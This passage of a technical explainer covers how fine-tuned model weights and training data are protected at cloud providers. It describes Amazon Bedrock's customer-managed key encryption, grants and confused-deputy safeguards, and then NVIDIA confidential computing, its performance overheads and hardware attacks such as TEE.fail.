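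Finished weights are the hardest data to avoid storing with the provider. A customer who runs the model elsewhere can download the weights and delete the provider's copy right away, but one who runs it on the provider's service has to leave them there for as long as the model is in use, often for months. Encrypting the weights with a customer-managed key gives the customer some control over the stored copies.

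## Amazon Bedrock: encrypting custom models under the customer's key

Amazon Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for running and fine-tuning models from Amazon, Meta and other companies. AWS keeps the fine-tuned weights in its own storage, but customers can choose to encrypt them with a key they control. Unlike the earlier cases, which were failures, this is a design, and most of the information about it comes from AWS.

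### A customization job from start to finish

The customer first needs a service role, an identity that Bedrock takes on to do the job. According to AWS's *Model customization access and security*, the customer can write the role by hand or, usually, let the web console create it. A trust policy names Bedrock as the service allowed to take on the role. A second policy lets the role read the training and validation data buckets and write to an output bucket, and the customer can narrow this access to one folder. The default identity for custom jobs on Vertex AI, by contrast, could open all of a project's storage.

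AWS's *Service roles* warns customers not to let a user pass Bedrock a role with more permissions than that user should have. Otherwise, as on Vertex AI, an employee could use a job to access a colleague's data.

Training runs in a "model deployment account" rather than the customer's account, according to AWS's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of an AWS talk, adds that the Bedrock team owns this account and directs the training from a separate one. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that there is one deployment account for each company that supplies models, and that the company can't access it. If so, many customers' fine-tuned Llama models are presumably in the same account, kept apart by access rules and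 encryption. Google instead dedicates each of its Vertex AI projects to a single customer project.

Bedrock makes a private copy of the base model and trains that copy, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*. Two customers' examples therefore shouldn't end up in the same training batch, which can happen at Tinker.

The job takes on the service role to download the examples from the customer's bucket. The customer can route this traffic through a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS. Bedrock then attaches a network interface to the VPC, and the customer can log all traffic in and out of the job's containers. The customer can also configure the bucket to reject requests from outside the VPC, much as Cursor now restricts where its providers can use its credentials.

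When the job ends, Bedrock writes the metrics to the customer's output bucket and the weights to a bucket that AWS controls. It keeps none of the training or validation data, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. The model may still repeat some of that data in its answers, and encryption doesn't prevent this because the people who see the answers are allowed to use the model. AWS advises customers to filter out confidential material before training. Anyone who forgets has to delete the model and train a new one.

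Customers had to buy reserved capacity to use a custom model until July 16, 2025, when Bedrock began letting them pay per token instead, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Since October 2025, they have also been able to start a new job from an earlier custom model. When a customer deletes a model, Bedrock automatically gives up its long-term permission to use the customer's key for that model.

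### How envelope encryption works

By default, Bedrock encrypts custom models with keys that AWS owns. This costs nothing, but customers can't see these keys, control them or check who has used them. Customers can instead use a customer-managed key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which AWS charges for.

Either way, the system uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. The second is often called a master key. In outline:

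1. Bedrock asks KMS for a data key. KMS returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under the master key.
2. Bedrock encrypts the weights with the readable data key and should then discard that key.
3. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key go into storage.
4. When Bedrock needs the model, it sends the encrypted data key to KMS, which decrypts it and sends it back.
5. Bedrock decrypts the weights with the data key and loads them.

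AWS explains that the master key never leaves KMS's tamper-resistant hardware unencrypted. The hardware has to process only a data key, typically 32 bytes long, rather than a full 16 GB model. A customer can switch to a new master key by re-encrypting only the data key.

A toy cipher encrypts a message by adding the key digit by digit and dropping any carries, so that 8 plus 7 gives 5. It decrypts by subtracting the key in the same way. Anyone could break this cipher, but its keys have the same roles as in a real one. Suppose customer 1's weights are the number 8351.

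| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights with data key 2946 | 8351 + 2946 | 0297 |
| Encrypt the data key with master key 7183 | 2946 + 7183 | 9029 |
| Store both results | | 0297 and 9029 |
| Later, recover the data key | 9029 − 7183 | 2946 |
| Recover the weights | 0297 − 2946 | 8351 |

### Who may ask for decryption

Bedrock needs the customer's permission to use the master key. KMS provides this through a grant, which lets a named party perform certain operations with one key. When a job starts, Bedrock creates a primary grant on the customer's behalf. This grant lets Bedrock request data keys, have KMS decrypt them and issue further grants, and it lasts until the customer deletes the model.

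Those further grants, called secondary grants, each cover one task, such as training or copying a model, and end when the task does. A component that trains a model therefore doesn't need a permanent right to decrypt it. But an attacker who took control of Bedrock's identity could use the primary grant to issue new secondary grants.

When someone tries to use a model, Bedrock also tests whether their role can decrypt a short piece of encrypted text stored beside the model. The key's policy therefore has to list every role that may use the model, and Bedrock's ordinary access rules still apply. If an administrator accidentally gives a colleague access to all custom models in Bedrock, the colleague still can't use a model whose key policy doesn't list their role.

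### When another customer gets the encrypted file

Suppose a mistake in the storage rules lets customer 2 copy customer 1's file, which contains the encrypted weights, 0297, and the encrypted data key, 9029. Customer 2's own master key is 5520. Decrypting the data key with it gives 9029 − 5520 = 4509, and decrypting the weights with that result gives 0297 − 4509 = 6798. The actual weights were 8351, so customer 2 has learned nothing useful.

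In the real system, customer 2 would get an error instead of a wrong number, because KMS encrypts with AES-GCM, which attaches a tag to the encrypted data and checks it before returning anything. Customer 2 can't have KMS decrypt the file with customer 1's key either, because the key's policy doesn't list customer 2.

The strongest argument for encrypting stored weights is that a thief who copies an adapter, however quickly, cannot use it without the key. Encryption also protects weights on lost disks and in forgotten backups.

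### When the service opens it for them

Customer 2 can't use customer 1's key, but Bedrock can. Suppose a bug lets customer 2 present the stolen file as their own model and ask Bedrock to load it. Bedrock sends the encrypted data key, 9029, to KMS. Because Bedrock holds a grant on customer 1's key, KMS decrypts the data key and returns 2946. Bedrock then uses it to recover the weights, 8351, and runs customer 1's model for customer 2, even though the encryption worked correctly.

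Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* defines it as a case where someone who lacks permission for an action gets a more privileged party to perform it. Bedrock's check on the caller's role should catch this attempt, because customer 2's role can't decrypt anything under customer 1's key. The example assumes the bug bypasses that check.

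The `aws:SourceAccount` condition provides a second barrier. When one AWS service calls another, the request can include the account number of the customer the first service is working for. Customer 1, whose account number is 111122223333, can limit a permission to requests with that number.

| Bedrock is working for | Account number in the request | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
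| Customer 1 | 111122223333 | KMS decrypts | KMS decrypts |
| Customer 2 | 444455556666 | KMS decrypts | KMS refuses |

The related condition `aws:SourceArn` is stricter and can limit a permission to one job or model. AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* strongly recommends using one of the two wherever a key policy names an AWS service directly.

AWS's instructions for Bedrock include both conditions in the service role's trust policy, where they protect the training data. Without them, a similar bug could let customer 2 start a job that names customer 1's role and dataset. Customer 2 would then get a model trained on customer 1's examples and could try to make it repeat them. AWS describes the conditions as optional here, so a customer who writes the role by hand has to remember to add them.

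The weights depend instead on the grant, which Bedrock writes. AWS requires a `SourceArn` limit on any grant that names a service in the field meant for services. However, AWS's sample record of a Bedrock grant, from May 2024, lists no limit. The sample may be old or abridged. The corresponding entry in a customer's own log shows whether their grant has a limit, and it is worth checking because a grant without one relies entirely on Bedrock's own checks.

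Amazon's database service limits its grant in another way, by requiring each request to include the identifier of one particular database. KMS includes such a label, called the encryption context, when it computes the tag, so a data key encrypted with one label can't be decrypted with another.

All of these conditions share a weakness, because KMS relies on Bedrock to identify the customer. If customer 2 finds a bug that makes Bedrock mistake them for customer 1, Bedrock's request to KMS will contain customer 1's number and KMS will decrypt.

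### What the customer gains

A customer can withdraw Bedrock's access by revoking the grant or editing the key's policy. A change to a grant usually takes effect within five minutes, after which Bedrock can no longer open the stored model. The customer doesn't have to rely on the provider to find and delete every copy, whereas Notion had to rely on Fireworks to do so. Revocation affects only copies encrypted under that key, so a copy made in another region under a second key remains usable.

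Revocation also can't retrieve weights that a thief has already copied in readable form, and it doesn't by itself erase weights from GPU memory. A customer who plans to rely on it in an emergency should try it on a test model and measure how long the model stays usable.

A customer-managed key also gives the customer a record of its use. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records the requests that Bedrock sends to KMS for the key, including the time, role and operation. Customers get no such record for keys that AWS owns. If someone monitors the log, an unexpected grant, or a decryption at an hour when nobody was using the model, could reveal an intruder. But the log doesn't record each use of the weights, because once Bedrock has the readable data key, it can decrypt the file any number of times without another entry.

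A company can also use separate keys to keep its own models apart. A consultancy that fine-tunes models for several clients in one AWS account can give each client's model its own key, with a policy that lists only the staff assigned to that client. If all the models shared one key, anyone who passed the key check for one model would pass it for all of them.

AWS also recommends a condition called `kms:ViaService`, which allows requests for the key only if they come through Bedrock. Someone who steals an employee's credentials then can't send a stolen file's data key directly to KMS for decryption, but can still query the model.

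### What stays readable

AWS's *Data encryption* lists protection for data at rest (in storage) and in transit (on the network), but not for data in use. Weights in GPU memory are readable, as are the examples during training, so an attacker with root control of the machine could copy both without contacting KMS. Keeping them encrypted while in use requires special hardware, which the next section covers.

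An attacker who can act as Bedrock doesn't even need access to the machine. As long as the grant stands, KMS will decrypt for anyone using Bedrock's credentials, including an intruder. For a model in daily use, the grant stands all the time. A customer-managed key would have been of limited use against a break-in like the first one at Fireworks if the stolen credentials could also be used to request decryption. It would still have left a record and let customers cut off access if they learned of the break-in in time.

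The same reasoning applies to the deployed model on Vertex AI that copied neighboring models' adapters. Encryption stops such an attack only if the identity that can read the files can't also use their keys. Giving one identity both rights is convenient, but that identity can then open the files as if they weren't encrypted.

### Promises, barriers and audits

AWS makes several assurances about custom models, and they differ in how a customer could check them.

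| Assurance | What stands behind it | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| AWS uses the training data only for the customer's own model | A promise | Rely on the contract |
| Bedrock doesn't keep the training data after the job | A promise and AWS's internal procedures | Read the auditors' reports |
| A role without access to the key can't use the model | A technical barrier | Try it with a second role |
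| Bedrock can't open the model after revocation | A technical barrier | Try it on a test model |
| AWS staff can't see customers' data | A technical design that customers can't inspect | Read the auditors' reports |

The first assurance needs a contract because encryption can't enforce it. Bedrock must be able to read the examples to train on them, and the same access would let it use them for other purposes. A customer could sue if AWS broke the promise, but only after finding out about it.

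The last one has exceptions. In answer to a common customer question, AWS says there is "no human access" to prompts and answers. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes "zero operator access", meaning that AWS's staff can't look at the data, but lists models for which this doesn't fully hold. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review those that an automatic filter flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days but mentions only automated checks. AWS doesn't share any of this data with the companies that made the models. The exceptions concern prompts and answers, not stored weights, but a customer who chooses a base model relying on the "no human access" statement could be surprised.

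Outside auditors check part of what customers can't see. AWS lists Bedrock in its SOC 1, 2 and 3 reports, under several ISO standards including 27001, and under FedRAMP Moderate, a US government program. For a typical SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests samples to see whether a company's stated controls worked over some months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has an orderly system for managing security. These audits are good evidence that AWS follows its procedures, such as those for approving staff access, but weaker evidence that no bug lets one customer reach another, because their main purpose isn't to search for such bugs. Wiz and Unit 42 did that kind of search at other companies.

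Audits of AWS also don't cover the customer's share of the work. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for the infrastructure and customers for how they use it. The customer's share here includes the service role, its conditions and the key's policy, and a mistake in any of them could undo much of the encryption's protection.

### What Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offer

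The other large providers make similar promises. Microsoft has told Azure OpenAI customers that nobody else can use their fine-tuned models, and OpenAI has promised the same for models trained on its platform. Google's terms for Vertex AI have instead ruled out training on customers' data without their permission. A promise not to share a customer's model and a promise not to train on the customer's data cover different harms, so a customer should look for both in the contract.

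Like AWS, Microsoft and Google encrypt stored models with their own keys by default and let customers substitute a key they manage. OpenAI has let business customers use keys held outside OpenAI for some stored content, but a customer would have to confirm whether this includes fine-tuned weights.

In practice, the services differ most in what remains after training. Bedrock reads the examples from the customer's own bucket, and Amazon says it keeps none. Customers of Microsoft and OpenAI commonly upload a file to the provider, where it stays until they delete it. The finished model also stays until the customer deletes it. A Bedrock customer who wants everything gone can delete the model and, if nothing else depends on the key, the key as well. Deleting the key makes any remaining encrypted copy unreadable, including one the customer might later need.

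## Confidential computing: decrypting weights only inside verified hardware

Bedrock decrypts a customer's model on a machine that AWS controls, so the customer has to trust AWS. Confidential computing reduces the need for this trust. The customer withholds the decryption key until the hardware has produced signed evidence that an approved program is running in a trusted execution environment, where the machine's operator can't read or change the program's memory. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin generations of data center GPUs support confidential computing.

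### How the key reaches the GPU

The GPU can't provide this protection alone. It needs a main processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never gets. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Two NVIDIA documents, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, describe the process. In outline:

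1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. From then on, the GPU refuses the host access to most of its settings and memory.
2. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the whole GPU to it.
3. NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive keys for the traffic between them.
4. The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware. The processor signs another on the software that the virtual machine started with.
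5. The customer's key server checks both reports, or has a verification service such as NVIDIA's check them.
6. If both are in order, the key server sends the virtual machine the keys for the weights and training data.
7. The program decrypts them and starts training. At the end, the system clears the GPU before the virtual machine shuts down.

The training program should also encrypt each checkpoint and the finished adapter inside the virtual machine before writing them to the provider's storage, and it should keep training examples out of the logs. Otherwise the operator could read the weights from storage and the examples from the logs.

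Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the H100 produces its report. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip at the factory. The GPU derives the key that signs its reports from such a secret and fingerprints of its firmware. Each report contains 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with values that NVIDIA has published for approved firmware and drivers. A chain of five certificates connects the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA for revoked certificates in the chain.

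The driver and the GPU agree on their secret in step 3 by a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if the host sees every message. In a toy version, both sides start from the public numbers 5 and 23. The driver picks the private number 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The GPU picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The driver then computes the remainder of 10⁷, and the GPU computes the remainder of 17³. Both get 14, which neither of them sent. Actual exchanges use numbers hundreds of digits long or elliptic curves, so an eavesdropper can't work out the result.

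The exchange alone doesn't prove what is at the other end. A malicious host could answer in the GPU's place and establish a shared secret with the driver. A signed report helps only if it is linked to the particular connection and machine, and a 2025 attack exploited the lack of such a link.

Once the job is running, the GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data again and puts it in a shared area of main memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. The encryption includes a counter that changes with every message, so the same data looks different each time and the GPU rejects an old message that somebody resends.

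### What each generation encrypts

Some data in confidential mode is encrypted, and some is readable but behind a barrier that blocks access from outside.

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access-controlled | Access-controlled, encryption unclear |
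| Links between GPUs | Readable in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's memory is unencrypted and that Blackwell adds memory encryption. NVIDIA's white paper mentions keys that encrypt GPU memory, but the passage covers Hopper and Blackwell together and gives no further detail, so a customer can't tell from it whether the two generations differ in this respect. The difference matters little in practice for now, because GPU memory sits in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the GPU. NVIDIA says confidential mode isn't meant to stop such sophisticated physical attacks.

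Hopper's links between GPUs are easier to reach. A Hopper GPU can encrypt traffic to other GPUs only by passing it through its copy engines, the circuits that move data, and NVIDIA found that this slowed some workloads. It therefore introduced Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs of a server to one virtual machine and sends data between them unencrypted. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the reply to a customer's question calls the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security" and concedes that a physical attacker could intercept this data. The attacker would need rare equipment and would probably have to modify the circuit board.

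Blackwell has encryption circuits in the links themselves, but the feature became usable only after the chips were available. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer found that the links didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and later confirmed that they worked with driver version 590. According to VentureBeat, Vera Rubin NVL72, the current generation's large system, extends the encryption to all the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

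### A private adapter on someone else's machine

In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) apply the same idea to a fine-tuned adapter. Their service involves a specialist company that owns the adapter, a client with confidential prompts, and a cloud operator that provides the machine. The client should get answers but not the adapter, the owner shouldn't see the prompts, and the operator should get neither the adapter nor the prompts. The base model is public. Everything runs on the main processor, in a virtual machine protected by TDX.

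The client and the owner connect separately, and each carries out the same checks before sending anything secret:

- The processor's report has to be new. Each party sends a random 32-byte number, and the report has to reflect it.
- Intel has to list the processor's security software as up to date.
- The record of how the virtual machine started has to match the firmware, operating system and program that the party has approved.
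- The report has to belong to the connection over which it arrived.

For the last check, the service computes a fingerprint

d = SHA-512(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L))

and the processor includes d in the report it signs. K is the public key of the encrypted connection, n is the random number and H(L) is a fingerprint of the startup record. The other inputs are the protocol version p, the session s, the role ρ (client or owner) and the identifier w of the program. If the operator intercepts the connection and substitutes its own key, the party's calculation gives a different d and the check fails. A report made for the client is no use for deceiving the owner either, because ρ differs.

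The owner then sends the adapter's 256-bit key. The program decrypts the adapter in the virtual machine's memory, compares it with its recorded fingerprint and checks that the matrices have the right shapes. It passes those same bytes to the software that runs the model, without writing them to disk or opening the file again. This prevents anyone from swapping the file between the check and its use. NVIDIA's container toolkit had a gap of this kind in 2024 that attackers could exploit. The client can send prompts only after the adapter has loaded.

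Li and colleagues tested the service on Google Cloud with models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. In one series of 12 restarts, both parties' checks passed in all 144 sessions. When an automatic update made an unplanned change to three entries in the startup menu, the verifier withheld the adapter's key, even though Intel still listed the machine as up to date. In a separate local test, the software rejected all four kinds of mismatched adapter package. With each model, the protected service gave exactly the same answers as the model running directly in the same virtual machine, on 400 dialogue turns, 100 dialogue summaries and 32 sets of meeting minutes.

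The protected service added 0.23 to 0.27 seconds per request on the larger test machine. On a smaller machine, requests to the smallest model took 6.3% longer. These figures mainly measure the overhead of the encrypted connection and the service around the model. They exclude the overhead of TDX itself, because the comparison model also ran under TDX.

The larger slowdown comes from doing without a GPU. In a separate comparison, the model with 8 billion weights produced 2 tokens per second on the protected processor and 72 on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode. The researchers verified the GPU's report but didn't extend the two-party release of secrets to the GPU.

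The service protects an adapter during use but not during training. Li and colleagues trained theirs on an ordinary workstation. A protected training service could use the same checks, but it would also have to protect the training examples, gradients, optimizer state and checkpoints, and it would need GPUs to finish in a reasonable time.

### What training costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured training on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without confidential mode. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they give their settings in detail. The extra training time in confidential mode came entirely from encrypting traffic between GPUs, while calculations inside each GPU ran at their usual speed.

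Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found far higher overhead in an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA's software for protected training on several GPUs was not yet available, so they wrote their own encryption code to imitate it. On a single GPU, their imitation came within 16% of the training time of a real H100 in confidential mode. The table shows their results for GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, next to the Blackwell results.

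| Workload | GPUs | Time compared with unprotected training |
|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 1.13 times |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 1.24 times |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200 | 1.11 times |
| GPT-2 XL, adjusted settings | 2, imitated encryption | 1.62 times |
| GPT-2 XL, adjusted settings | 4, imitated encryption | 3.03 times |
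| GPT-2 XL, default settings | 4, imitated encryption | 41.6 times |

At 1.13 times the normal time, a ten-hour job takes 11 hours and 18 minutes. The 8-bit format is meant to speed up training, but on this model it was slightly slower than the 16-bit format even without protection, so a customer would have had no reason to choose it.

### Why several GPUs cost more than one

When training runs on one GPU, the weights, gradients and optimizer state stay in GPU memory, so only the examples, commands and an occasional checkpoint cross the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, a model answering prompts needed about 185 commands per step, which lengthened a 4.5-millisecond step by more than 2 milliseconds, or about half. With another model, they reduced the slowdown to below 1%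 by grouping the commands and patching the software.

The single-GPU tests covered only answering prompts. Training steps usually last much longer, so a fixed delay per command should matter less. One training step of the model with 41 billion weights took 14 seconds on the eight GPUs.

Several GPUs have to exchange results in every step. Lee and colleagues studied data parallelism, in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. Every piece needs encryption when it leaves one GPU and decryption when it reaches the next, along with a tag that shows whether anyone has altered it. If the software starts k exchanges per step among n GPUs, the number of these operations for each GPU is

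4 × k × (n − 1)

For ResNet-50, an image-recognition model with 5 exchanges per step, four GPUs give 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per step, which gives 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. Training software normally uses many small exchanges because they can take place while the GPU is still calculating. Encryption adds time to each exchange, so fewer, larger ones work better. When the researchers made the exchanges about ten times as large, the number fell by 94%. Each took 1.6 times as long to protect, so the total time spent on protection fell by 90%.

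The 41.6-fold slowdown is close to a worst case. Each GPU processed only one example per step, so it calculated little between exchanges of the entire model's gradients. The encryption also ran as ordinary GPU software. Blackwell encrypts in the links themselves, and its links carried 11% to 18% less data per second with encryption on. The Blackwell figures are the better guide for a provider with current hardware, though those tests also divided the work differently. In the two 41-billion-weight tests, the GPUs split each layer among themselves and exchanged intermediate results.

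None of these tests involved training adapters. With data parallelism, protecting an adapter job should add much less overhead than protecting full fine-tuning, because the GPUs exchange gradients only for the weights they train. For a rank-16 adapter on a model with 8 billion weights, that is 84 MB per exchange, compared with 16 GB for full fine-tuning. If the base model is too big for one GPU and the provider splits its layers, the GPUs still have to exchange intermediate results, even if the base model is frozen. The overhead for such an adapter job may well be roughly the 10% to 13% that Asad and Grunseid give for training in general.

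Moving data off the GPUs is also slower. In their tests, encrypted transfers between main memory and a GPU reached about 10 GB per second at best, compared with more than 50 without protection. This would slow every step of a job that keeps its optimizer state in main memory to save GPU memory. Training across several servers is harder still. Confidential mode blocks RDMA between the network card and GPU memory, so the data has to go through main memory. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much time this adds.

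### TEE.fail and forged reports

Confidential computing depends on the secrecy of the keys that sign attestation reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys. The attacker must both place a small device between a memory module and its slot and control the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

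The device records encrypted data on its way to and from memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), this is enough to reveal data because Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt main memory without a counter, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted value. For example, if the processor always stores 0 as 58 and 1 as 91 at one address, an attacker who has learned these two pairs and sees 91, 58, 58, 91 there knows that the program wrote 1, 0, 0, 1. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary that maps encrypted values to readable ones.

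With an extracted key, an attacker can sign a report stating that an unprotected machine is protected. The GPU's own report doesn't expose the false claim, because NVIDIA's reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. The attacker can therefore submit a valid report from a genuine GPU elsewhere. The customer's key server then accepts both reports and releases the decryption key, and the job runs on a machine where the operator can read everything.

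In a version of the white paper dated two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against devices that tap main memory among NVIDIA's goals for confidential mode. Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. *TEE Anchor* argues that a fix would require new encryption circuits in the processor and that waiting for one isn't realistic as of 2026. Intel once sold consumer chips whose encryption varied with every write, but discontinued the feature, partly because it was slow.

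Other customers usually can't open a server and insert a device, so TEE.fail matters less for attacks between customers than for attacks by the operator, its staff or anyone else who can get into the data center. But if the victim's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker doesn't need access to the server the victim is supposed to use, and can instead extract a key from a machine in their own office. An intruder who had taken over part of the provider's network could use that key to redirect a job.

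*TEE Anchor* therefore proposes that another organization, as well as the manufacturer, should endorse machines. For example, a customer's key server could accept only processors that a known cloud company lists as located in its guarded data centers. This is a sensible defense against outsiders, but it requires customers to place some trust in the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

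Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a report that describes a processor as fully updated, whatever software it was actually running. A customer whose key server can distinguish processor generations could refuse to release keys to Milan processors.

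### Bugs, side channels and trust in the chip maker

A valid report shows which software started, but not whether it has bugs. If a customer approves a training program that writes examples to a readable log, the examples will leak even if the hardware works correctly. Loading a malicious pickle file inside the protected virtual machine would likewise give the attacker's code access to everything there.

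The best answer is to put as little software as possible inside the boundary. Li and colleagues used a read-only system without remote consoles, debugging tools or the ability to load additional kernel modules. A key server can also refuse machines that lack a known fix. This would help against outdated toolkits like the ones Nanos and colleagues found, if the attestation report covers them, but every legitimate update needs approval too. After the startup menu changed, the service would have stayed offline if the adapter's owner had not approved the new version.

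The operator can still observe a protected job from outside. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of the driver's commands but left their headers readable in shared memory. A malicious host could follow the sequence of commands and possibly repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The duration of larger transfers also hinted at their size. The researchers did not recover weights or training data this way, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. On the CPU side, other researchers have counted the instructions a TDX virtual machine executes or made it run one instruction at a time.

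NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what a job is doing. An operator can still see when a job starts, how long it lasts, and how much data goes in and out. For a fine-tuning customer, that information is comparable to what competitors could have learned from the exposed dashboards in the SemiAnalysis audit. A customer who wants to hide an adapter's size would have to pad the adapter's file and checkpoints to a standard size.

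Customers also have to trust the chip makers. NVIDIA designs the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values used to check it and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. Much of the software is closed source. Gu and colleagues could see that the driver library used by ordinary GPU programs obtained encryption keys for datasets and weights, but they couldn't inspect how it used the keys. They also found that a host could still read 1,042 locations in the H100's control settings in confidential mode, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of them do.

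Every customer of a GPU service already relies on NVIDIA's chips, so confidential computing doesn't require them to trust a new company. It does make their security depend more on the chip makers' keys and code, and a failure at one chip maker can undo the protection another provides. An attacker who takes over the confidential virtual machine also gets the driver's keys to the GPU. Confidential computing is still worthwhile for most customers, because a few engineers at Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are less likely than someone with access to the provider's systems to be interested in one company's adapter.

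### Customers inside the same boundary

Confidential computing separates a virtual machine from the host and everything else on it, but it doesn't separate customers whose jobs run in the same program inside the virtual machine. If two customers release their keys to a shared training program, both adapters and both sets of examples are readable in that program's memory. A wrong row table or a reused page of memory could then pass one customer's data to the other while both reports remain valid.

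The reports can still be somewhat useful to customers who share a program. If the provider publishes the code, someone can examine it and record its fingerprint. A customer can then verify that the provider is running that version and not one with an added function that copies adapters. Whether the published version keeps customers apart depends on its code.

The safer arrangement gives each customer a separate confidential virtual machine. Li and colleagues do this, with one adapter in each machine. In NVIDIA's confidential modes, a virtual machine receives whole GPUs that no other virtual machine can use at the same time. Customers also can't take turns on a GPU through time-slicing, which prevents the leaks and memory attacks that require two customers on one GPU. As with ordinary virtual machines, customers can't share a copy of the base model. On Hopper, a customer gets either one GPU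 or all eight, so a customer whose job needs two has to pay for eight or give up the protection.

Confidential computing could help a great deal against a break-in like the one at Fireworks. An attacker with the provider's credentials could copy the encrypted files and even start the approved program, but the customer's key server would release the keys only into that program. To get the weights, the attacker would have to exploit a flaw in that program or forge the reports. This works only if the customer runs the key server or has someone independent run it. If the provider's own staff can change which programs the key server accepts, an attacker with their credentials can add one that prints the weights.

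### Where customers can get it

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* listed only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as offering H100s in confidential mode for regular use. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* has since listed 11 cloud providers that are adopting confidential computing: Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave, Lambda, Vultr, Nebius, Nscale, IREN, Firmus, GMI Cloud and SpaceXAI.

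These companies rent out machines, and though they have adopted the technology, they don't necessarily use it in a ready-made fine-tuning service. A customer who rents a confidential machine can install a training program, run a key server and fine-tune a model there, but has to do the work that a fine-tuning company would otherwise do.

A fine-tuning company could rent such machines and offer protected jobs to its own customers. Those customers would need the reports for their own jobs, the fingerprint of the training program and control over the release of their keys, not just a statement that the company uses confidential GPUs. Without these, the hardware may keep the cloud's staff out, but the customers still have to trust the fine-tuning company about what happens inside.
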